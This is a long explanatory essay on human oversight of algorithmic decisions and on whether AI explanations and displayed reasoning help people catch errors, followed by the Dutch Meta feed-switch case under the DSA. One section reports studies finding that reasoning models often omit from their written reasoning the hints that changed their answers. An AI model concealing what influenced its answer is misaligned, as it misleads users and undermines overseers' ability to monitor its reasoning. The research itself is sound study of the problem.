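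Some of the evidence comes from Green's own experiments. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online participants to predict how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. They also used the scores unevenly, raising their estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. Sele and Chugunova's participants fit the same pattern, as they tended to leave the worst recommendations unchanged.

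Workplaces add pressures that a laboratory lacks. When Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, clerks were allowed to change the result. The digital rights group Panoptykon found that they changed fewer than one in 100. The algorithm may have been right in the other cases, but clerks had little time for each one, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that the company hadn't shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

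The best counter-evidence comes from an American child welfare hotline, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. The car-parts buyers who beat their stocking tool on new products had a similar advantage.

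This suggests a reply to Green that fits CK's situation. Most of the evidence concerns reviewers who check a stream of outputs using much the same information as the algorithm. Someone who contests a decision brings new information and helps the reviewer find the mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all finds one error in every 20 files, and could easily stop looking. If the reviewer instead sees only contested refusals, and 40% of the wrongly refused people contest the decision compared with 4% of the rest, then 20 of the 58 files contain an error, or about one in three.

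The calculation also shows why relying on complaints is a weak safeguard, since 30 wrongly refused people never complain. Real figures can be far worse. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that patients with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the denials appealed. Not all of those denials were automated, and people presumably appeal their strongest cases, but the low appeal rate and high reversal rate together suggest that many others had a case worth making. Few people will appeal if the company tells them only that it weighted their data equally.

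Research on contestable AI aims to make automated decisions easier to challenge, without relying entirely on individuals to do it. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink and colleagues, 2023) reviews proposals for keeping AI systems open to dispute throughout their life. The proposals combine explanations and requests for human review with built-in safeguards, interactive controls, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. On this view, an organisation should treat a successful challenge as evidence about the system and look for other people with the same problem. Under Article 22, by contrast, a phone company could correct CK's result and leave everyone else's unchanged.

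People subject to automated decisions seem to value the chance to object more than human oversight. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision under different conditions. Explanations made the information people received seem fairer, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected how fair people thought the decision was. People can think a procedure is fair even when it corrects nothing, so the study supports a right to contest decisions but does not show that the right works.

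As a remedy, Green proposes that an agency wanting to use an algorithm first justify using one at all and produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job expected of them. The public would then have a say before the agency went ahead. Neither Article 22 nor California's rules require an organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. The AI Act comes closer because it requires providers to design for effective oversight, but telling overseers about automation bias doesn't prove that they can resist it. Researchers have directly tested whether showing overseers the system's reasons would help.

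## Showing an AI's reasons: do people catch more errors?

A clerk who reviews an algorithm's decisions has to accept or reject each one, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot a factual question. Many products show reasons to help them choose. (CK needed an explanation for a different purpose, to contest a decision already made.) The reasons come in several forms:

- Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most affected the result, such as the word "stale" in a beer review that the software classes as negative.
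- Confidence figures state how likely the answer is to be right. They help only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.
- Sources are links to outside material that users can check for themselves.
- Written explanations argue for the answer in prose. A language model can produce one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.
- Displayed reasoning is the text of a model's intermediate steps, or a summary of it, shown beside the answer.

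Ideally, showing an AI's reasons would lead people to accept more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Experimenters test this by mixing wrong answers in with right ones and counting how many of each people accept.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Counting only how often people reach the right answer can hide overreliance. In an invented example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user who rejects its answer is right half the time.

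| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Answers rejected | 28 | 16 |
| Rejected cases the user then gets right | 14 | 8 |
| Total correct | 78 | 80 |

The explanations raise the user's score by two, but the user rejects only 8 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 12. The user would also score 80 by accepting everything without reading it.

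The gain depends on how often the AI is right. The user would get half of these cases right without the AI's answer, so each additional right answer they accept adds half a point on average, and each additional wrong one subtracts half a point. In the table, the user goes from accepting 80% of right answers to 90%, and from 40% of wrong answers to 60%. This change raises the score only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the AI were right in only 50 of 100 cases, the score would fall from 60 to 57.5.

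### When checking is cheap

Early studies often found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI alone did better than the people it was advising, so they could have improved just by deferring to it more. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed this out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) and ran their own tests with an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlights or, for the logic questions, short written arguments.

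On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on this task or the others.

These averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Bansal and colleagues also tested a version that gave reasons for the second most likely answer too when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence answers less often, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

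Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave a more hopeful account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people skip an explanation when checking it takes about as much work as doing the task themselves. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

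The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, because following a coloured line is far easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct one rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, which suggests they skip checking partly because the reward is too small for the effort.

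In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. That version is less realistic than the ordinary highlights, because software that can tell where its own path breaks the rules could find another path. But even the ordinary highlights had an advantage that many explanations lack, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake.

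### Explanations, sources and reasoning from language models

Language models write fluent explanations in which mistakes may be invisible. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers used real chatbots to write explanations for both the right and the wrong answers, and varied whether participants saw an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

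| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with wrong answers more than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both. Adding only sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but showing an explanation alongside the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

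However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still got the question wrong, even though the sources were generally accurate.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. In the one for Brazil, the answer was yes, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. This fits the maze result, since a contradiction on the page is easy to check. But a model that wrote more consistent explanations without becoming more accurate would remove this clue.

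Agreement between different parts of an AI's assessment can also persuade people. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI more, even though the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the two conflicted, seeing the conflict didn't change people's decisions. Ignoring the conflict did no harm in this experiment, because it didn't indicate whether the AI was right. Outside the laboratory it often does, and the study can't show whether people would learn to use it.

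Written explanations made participants in Mishra and colleagues' study more accurate, but also made them follow the AI more whether or not it was right. The invented example has the same pattern. When an AI is right three times in four, accepting more of its answers makes people more accurate even if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

Fewer studies have tested displayed reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 high school graduates each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The last column below is calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

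| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. That describes the one-sided argument fairly well, but it seems too strong for the full reasoning, where acceptance was 15 points higher for right answers and hardly higher for wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, several of these differences could be noise. The arguments for and against look most promising, because only that group accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers. Even so, the two best groups judged only 60% of answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

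People may catch more errors when they are able to check the steps themselves. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people recruited in university classes the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 on short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. The reasoning came in six formats, and the researchers planted a single error in some of the texts. In plain step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound texts. In the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they identified 57.1% of faulty steps and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of sound texts. Each percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a company that chose its format by asking users which they liked could easily choose one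 in which they miss more errors.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors. Showing the reasoning may therefore help people least when the model agrees with their mistaken view.

Measures that lower people's trust in an AI don't always reduce their reliance on it. The 26 participants in *PaperTrail* (2026) used a research assistant that matched each claim in its answers to evidence in the papers. They trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation,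 and people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

### Is displayed reasoning true to what the model did?

Lim and colleagues tested whether people could find a mistake in the text. They set aside the text's faithfulness, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as the extent to which the stated steps match the model's actual reasoning. That reasoning is hard to read from the model's internal calculations, so researchers look for mismatches between what the text states and how the model behaves.

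Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used planted hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* to test whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers.

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different option. In one version the user mentions that a Stanford professor favours that option. In another, the answer appears in the question's hidden formatting data.
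3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

When a model switches its answer after seeing a hint, the switch is good evidence that the hint affected the answer, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint leaves out something that mattered. Across six types of hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

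Users can give a chatbot a hint like the professor hint by saying which answer they think is right. If the chatbot replies with a page of reasoning that reaches the same answer without mentioning their suggestion, they will probably take this as independent confirmation, when the model may only be repeating their guess.

The test covers only hints that change the model's answer, and a simple hint can do that without the model needing to write anything about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the written reasoning is much more reliable when the task is too complex for the model to do without writing out the steps. Reasoning about a long calculation might therefore be more reliable than reasoning about which of four options to pick.

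Both models in Chen and colleagues' study are now old, and faithfulness varies between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training, although the work tested only hints that invited flattery. It also describes evidence that a model's internal reasoning text may be more faithful than its visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also concerns a divergence between reasoning text and final answers, in open-weight models. But the leading commercial products show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, according to Palod and colleagues, and a summary can leave out the only sentence that mentioned the hint.

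Users may be able to check an AI's stated argument even if it is unfaithful, and faithful reasoning can still be wrong. A student who wants to know whether a proof works needs only the proof. Someone asking a chatbot to choose between two pension plans has more reason to care about faithfulness, because an undisclosed influence on the recommendation could matter more than any of the reasons given.

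### Labelling a message as AI-written

The simplest kind of transparency is to label a text as AI-generated. If Susser and colleagues are right that people can allow for an influence they know about, such a label should make the text less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

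The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than 90% of people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

In *Working With AI to Persuade* (2023), Karinshak and colleagues found that people said they preferred pro-vaccination messages without an AI label. But people can like a message less without resisting it. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading.

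Readers who ignored the label may have been right to, because the quality of an argument for paying athletes depends on its reasons, not on who wrote it. A label should matter more for a message that relies on its author's experience, such as a restaurant review or a nurse's account of a night shift, because an AI has not eaten the meal or worked the shift. Gallegos and colleagues tested policy arguments, so their result doesn't cover such messages. It also provides little evidence about reminders that a companion app is not human, which have a different aim. But it does suggest that a law requiring labels on political messages would leave the messages with most of their persuasive power.

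### Making people think first

Designers can try to make people do some of the checking they would otherwise skip. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing. They had 199 online workers look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. One group had to choose before seeing the advice and could then revise their choice. Another waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third saw it only after clicking a button.

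When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with ordinary explanations followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing groups. People with ordinary explanations picked the right ingredient in 8% of these cases, compared with 27% in the forcing groups. People with no AI picked correctly 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

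Across all the meals, the forcing groups were about as accurate as the others (57% and 56%). As Vasconcelos and colleagues note, forcing also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forcing significantly reduced mistakes after bad advice only among people who enjoy mental effort, so a company that adopted forcing for everyone would help some users much more than others.

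In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six kinds of friction in a chatbot. Each of the 24 participants wrote one paragraph with each version, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. They then rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for the ordinary chatbot was 2.00.

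| What the chatbot did | Rise in sense of ownership |
|---|---|
| Answered only with questions | 2.25 |
| Required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many | 1.92 |
| Limited each reply to one sentence | 1.38 |
| Hid the reply again after every 15 seconds of reading | 1.21 |
| Asked users to draft their own answer before it replied | 1.04 |
| Showed the reply only while users held down four keys | 1.00 |
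| No chatbot | 2.71 |

Every version also increased the workload. People took about three minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word rule. All six versions took longer on average than writing without AI, so a user who only wanted to feel that the text was theirs would have done better not to use the chatbot.

The case for friction is stronger on memory. When participants later tried to recall what they had written, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for the paragraph written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for the one they wrote alone. The version that answered only with questions raised recall by 0.40 over the ordinary chatbot. The other versions also improved recall, except the one that asked for a draft first.

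Some participants got around the friction. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Having to let go of the keys or losing the text after 15 seconds kept participants busy with the interface, whereas a question about their argument gave them something to think about. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught more errors, and a strong sense of ownership could even make someone less inclined to check a false claim they now regard as their own.

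### Warning users when an output may be wrong

Forcing people to think about every answer wastes effort on the ones that are right. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) proposes telling users when to be careful. Other technologies often give such warnings. A radiologist can see that a patient has started breathing during a scan and pause it, because the image will be unreliable. An AI system's bad outputs usually look just like its good ones, so users can't tell when to question them. The paper counts this as a loss of autonomy, because people can no longer track whether their decisions serve their own aims.

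They suggest two types of signal. One warns that the system may be unreliable in a particular case, for example because the input is unlike anything in its training data. Software for detecting such outliers already exists. The other provides a fact that the system did not take into account. Their example is NarxCare, an American system that uses a patient's history of medication purchases to estimate the risk of opioid addiction. The history can include painkillers bought for a pet, and a supporting program could show that a vet had prescribed them.

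Buijsman and colleagues note that AI systems can be highly confident and badly wrong, so a confidence figure may not be an adequate substitute for what they propose. They acknowledge that evidence for their proposal is still lacking. The warnings that helped people adjust forecasts in DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' study offer some indirect support.

How much a warning helps depends on what the user can do about it. In this example, the invented AI is again right in 80 of 100 cases, and the user accepts every answer that has no warning and decides the flagged cases alone, getting half of them right. If 12 of 20 flagged answers are wrong, the user gets 10 of those cases right, compared with 8 from accepting the AI's answers, so the total rises from 80 to 82. If only 6 of the 20 are wrong, accepting the AI's answers would have given 14, so the total falls to 76. The second warning still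 picks out errors better than chance, since 30% of the flagged answers are wrong compared with 20% overall, but it lowers the total because the AI is still more accurate than the user on those cases.

A good warning might therefore need to include some help, such as the vet's prescription itself or the name of a colleague to ask. Doctors who use NarxCare also risk losing their licence or being prosecuted if they prescribe more than the system advises, because it can mark them as overprescribers. Even if a note about the dog's painkillers showed them that the score was wrong, they would still face these risks if they ignored the score.

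## Meta's feed switch in the Netherlands: a choice that did not last

Social media apps rank posts again every time someone opens them, so overriding the ranking is of little use unless the override lasts. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to stop undoing its Dutch users' choice of feed. The digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom had brought the case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms.

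### How profiling orders a feed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. The standard feeds on Facebook and Instagram rely on profiling, which uses a record of each person's behaviour to predict what will hold their attention. According to Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), the official extract of its summons, this record includes clicks, searches, comments, likes, and the videos a person watches or forwards. Meta also pools data from its platforms, so what people do on Instagram can help train the system that ranks posts on Facebook.

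Meta keeps most of the details secret, but such systems generally turn predictions about a user's reactions into a score for each post. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 10. If the software estimates that a user has a 40% chance of liking their sister's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it, the photo scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A stranger's angry video with a 10% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment scores 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so it goes first, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. The ranking depends on how many points the company gives to each reaction.

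A chronological feed needs no predictions because it shows only posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The sister's photo appears when she posts it, and the stranger's video doesn't appear.

Meta has a commercial reason to prefer a feed based on profiling. People who stay longer see more advertisements, and a feed without profiling could shorten their visits, as *Complaint against Meta Platforms* (Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF, 2025) points out.

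### What the Digital Services Act requires

Three articles of the DSA matter here, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022).

- Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.
- Article 27 requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use, and the reasons for the relative importance of those criteria. If users have several ranking options, they must be able to select and change their preferred one at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking happens.
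- Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems.

The ban on manipulation is broader than either of the philosophical accounts in the first section. Recital 67 of the DSA describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". A court doesn't have to find that the influence was hidden, as Susser and colleagues' account requires, or work out what the designers cared about, as Klenk's original account requires. The weeping mascot could break the rule simply by distorting or impairing users' choices. However, Article 25 doesn't cover practices that already fall under the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which excludes many of the most common dark patterns.

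The transparency duty is fairly weak. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that platforms don't have to disclose every criterion or its exact weight. In the invented example, the company would have to explain that comments matter more than likes, and why, but not that a comment counts ten times as much. Bits of Freedom alleged that Meta fell short of even this, because its explanation was several clicks away from the terms and conditions, named only some of the signals in vague language, and omitted their relative importance. The orders that Bits of Freedom won cover the switch between feeds, not the explanation.

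None of the three articles expressly requires the feed without profiling to be the default. Users who never use the control will keep seeing the profiled feed. The dispute was about users who had chosen the feed without profiling.

### A feed behind a logo

According to the summons, Meta had offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022. To choose one in Instagram on Android, users had to tap the Instagram logo, though nothing on the screen suggested that it was a menu. On an iPhone, a small "v" beside the words "For you" opened the same choice. Facebook put its chronological feed in a separate menu. The organisations behind the April 2025 complaint had checked these menus three times since February 2024. Between the last two checks, in July 2024 and March 2025, they saw one slight change, when Meta moved the "Feeds" box from the bottom of Facebook's menu page to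 the top.

People who found the chronological feed got a poorer product, because they had to go back to the profiled feed to reach their direct messages or the overview of recent activity. A prominent arrow pointed to the profiled feed.

Meta also didn't save the choice, so anyone who closed and reopened the app was back in the profiled feed. The same thing happened in reels, the short-video section, and in the comments, where users who chose chronological order under one post had to choose it again under the next. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have had to pick the chronological feed 3,650 times a year, not counting the times reading a message switched them back.

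Article 27 gives people a right to select their "preferred option", which sounds much more like a lasting setting than a quick look. Meta could reasonably have argued that some choices are only meant to be temporary. Shoppers who sort a web shop's coats by price don't expect its shoes to be sorted that way next month, and someone who taps "Following" on Instagram may just want a quick look at what friends have posted. But a company that is unsure what a user wants can ask once whether to keep the choice. Meta instead treated every choice as temporary and returned users to the feed that earned it more money.

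### The ruling of October 2025

Bits of Freedom first turned to regulators by joining the April complaint to Ireland's media regulator, which oversees Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. The regulator forwarded part of the complaint to the European Commission. Then the Dutch government fell, and an election followed on 29 October. In an interview in *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025), Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom explained that a Commission decision would apply across Europe but could take months. A Dutch court could rule faster through summary proceedings, a procedure for urgent cases, but its ruling would apply only in the Netherlands, where about 9.9 million people use Facebook and 8.2 million use Instagram.

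The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October, less than four weeks after the summons. It found that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38 because the option without profiling was not directly and easily accessible in several parts of the apps. According to a Dutch government summary published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the court also held that an option must persist to count as a preferred option.

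The court based that rule on the difference between two kinds of action. Choosing the chronological feed takes a deliberate step, so the user probably means it. Moving to another part of the app or closing it does not show that the user wants to go back to profiling, yet Meta reversed the user's choice when either happened. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) reports that the court found it plausible that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue". The court called the resets a dark pattern and a significant interference with users' autonomy.

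The court did not measure choice fatigue, and in summary proceedings it didn't have to. The conclusion hardly depends on fatigue, because even a user who never tired and switched back every time would be doing work that served only Meta.

Meta had to do two things within two weeks:

1. keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling when the user moves to another section, and when they close and reopen the app or website;
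2. make that choice directly and easily accessible on the Instagram home page for Android, on the Facebook home page, and in the reels sections of both platforms.

Meta would owe €100,000 for each day or part of a day on which it failed to comply fully, up to a maximum of €5 million. Unlike a fine, this penalty payment is due only if Meta disobeys, and it goes to Bits of Freedom instead of the state.

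The court did not decide whether Meta could remove functions from the chronological feed. Bits of Freedom had complained about this but had not asked for an order on it. The first order helps indirectly, because users can now read their messages without losing their choice of feed. But a platform could still comply with both orders while making the alternative feed less useful, and users who care about the missing functions would switch back. Removing functions would be harder to challenge than a reset, since a court would have to decide which functions a feed needs.

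Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. By that timetable, the order would have expired long before Meta could carry it out. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri takes the two arguments together as a sign that the company never meant to comply. That may be too harsh, as lawyers often make inconsistent arguments in the hope that one will succeed. Publicly, Meta said the matter belonged to European regulators, not national courts. Zenger replied that either can enforce the DSA, and that Meta was talking about procedure to avoid the substance.

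### The new switch and the appeal

The changes came too late for the election. Meta asked for the orders to be suspended until 31 January 2026, because the changes affected the core of its systems, had to pass privacy and security tests, and needed approval from Apple and Google. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) gave it until 31 December, accepting that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks.

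Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026. Most Dutch users have since been able to choose between a feed that Meta compiles from their profile and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, and the app keeps their choice. About 4% of users were due to keep the old version until mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs. If the share was the same on both platforms, that was roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram.

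One working day before the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in full proceedings. The remaining dispute was mainly about urgency, the two-week deadline and the penalty. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore left the orders in place on 10 March without reviewing the reasoning about persistence and dark patterns, on which only the lower court has ruled.

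The appeal court did double the maximum penalty, from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50. The judges thought the original maximum was too weak an incentive for a company of Meta's means. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

Nobody has established that Meta owes any of this money. The penalty clause took effect on 1 January, five days before the changes, and it also applies to partial failures. If the 4% count as a failure, penalties kept accruing after 6 January and passed the old ceiling on 19 February. In August 2026 Meta and Bits of Freedom were still discussing whether the company had carried out all the orders in time.

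Bits of Freedom lost on a smaller point. It argued that the "v" on the iPhone version of Instagram and the same symbol in the comments were too obscure, but the judges disagreed because a downward arrow is a common sign for a menu. A small arrow therefore passes the test of direct and easy access, while a logo with no sign that it opens a menu fails. The judges relied on what seemed plausible, but a study that asked a few hundred users to find the chronological feed would have been better evidence.

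Checking that the new switch worked took months. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes how its staff repeatedly tested the apps with help from users, lawyers and technical experts. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often tested different versions of a screen on different groups to see which worked best. When testers saw an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it was one of these trials, a bug or a refusal to comply. What happened on one person's phone was therefore weak evidence of what happened on others, even though in principle anyone can check whether a setting lasts by using the product. By 26 August, Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders.

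The switch is still not secure, because Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri points out that a win for Meta could bring back the feed that other Europeans have. The company told Sterling (2026), in *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, that it was confident it complied with the DSA. The CJEU has the final say on what the DSA means, as the Dutch government reminded parliament in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

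Elsewhere in the EU, users are waiting for the Commission, which has not issued an official interpretation of the rule on accessible controls. EDRi (2026) has filed a similar complaint about YouTube, saying that the platform's option without profiling is counter-intuitive and hard to reach. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the "addictive" design of Instagram and Facebook breaks the DSA. Meta must change key features or risk a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). That case is about how addictive the feed itself is, as is the proposal to put an off switch for addictive features in the Digital Fairness Act.

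### Firefox and Microsoft 365

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a persistent switch without a court order. In *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026), it announced a settings page for the browser's AI features, such as translation and a sidebar chatbot. Users can manage these features separately or block them all with one switch, which also stops pop-ups promoting them. Mozilla says these preferences stay in place across updates.

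Firefox's switch also applies to AI features that Mozilla adds later. This matters because a company can respect every choice its users make and still wear them down by launching new features that are on by default. The Dutch orders protect a choice between feeds in the sections that existed in 2025. If Meta added a new section with its own profiled feed, users would presumably have to find another switch, although Article 38 would require Meta to provide one. Firefox's switch is limited too, because it controls the browser but not the websites people visit with it.

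In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over Microsoft 365, its subscription to Word, Excel and other office software. Microsoft had added its AI assistant, Copilot, and raised the annual price of a personal plan from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers they could accept the change or cancel. There was also a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but subscribers saw it only if they started to cancel. In November Microsoft apologised for not having been clearer and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan.

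According to these allegations, the Classic plan did what its users wanted and saved them A$50 a year, but people had to start cancelling their subscription to discover it. Those most attached to Word and Excel were the least likely to do that, so the design hid the cheaper plan most effectively from the customers who most needed it.

### Do feed controls change anything?

A control that is easy to find and keeps the user's setting may still have very little effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla tested the buttons that YouTube offers people who don't like a recommendation. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. The button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group of volunteers, and none for a control group. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected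 ones.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

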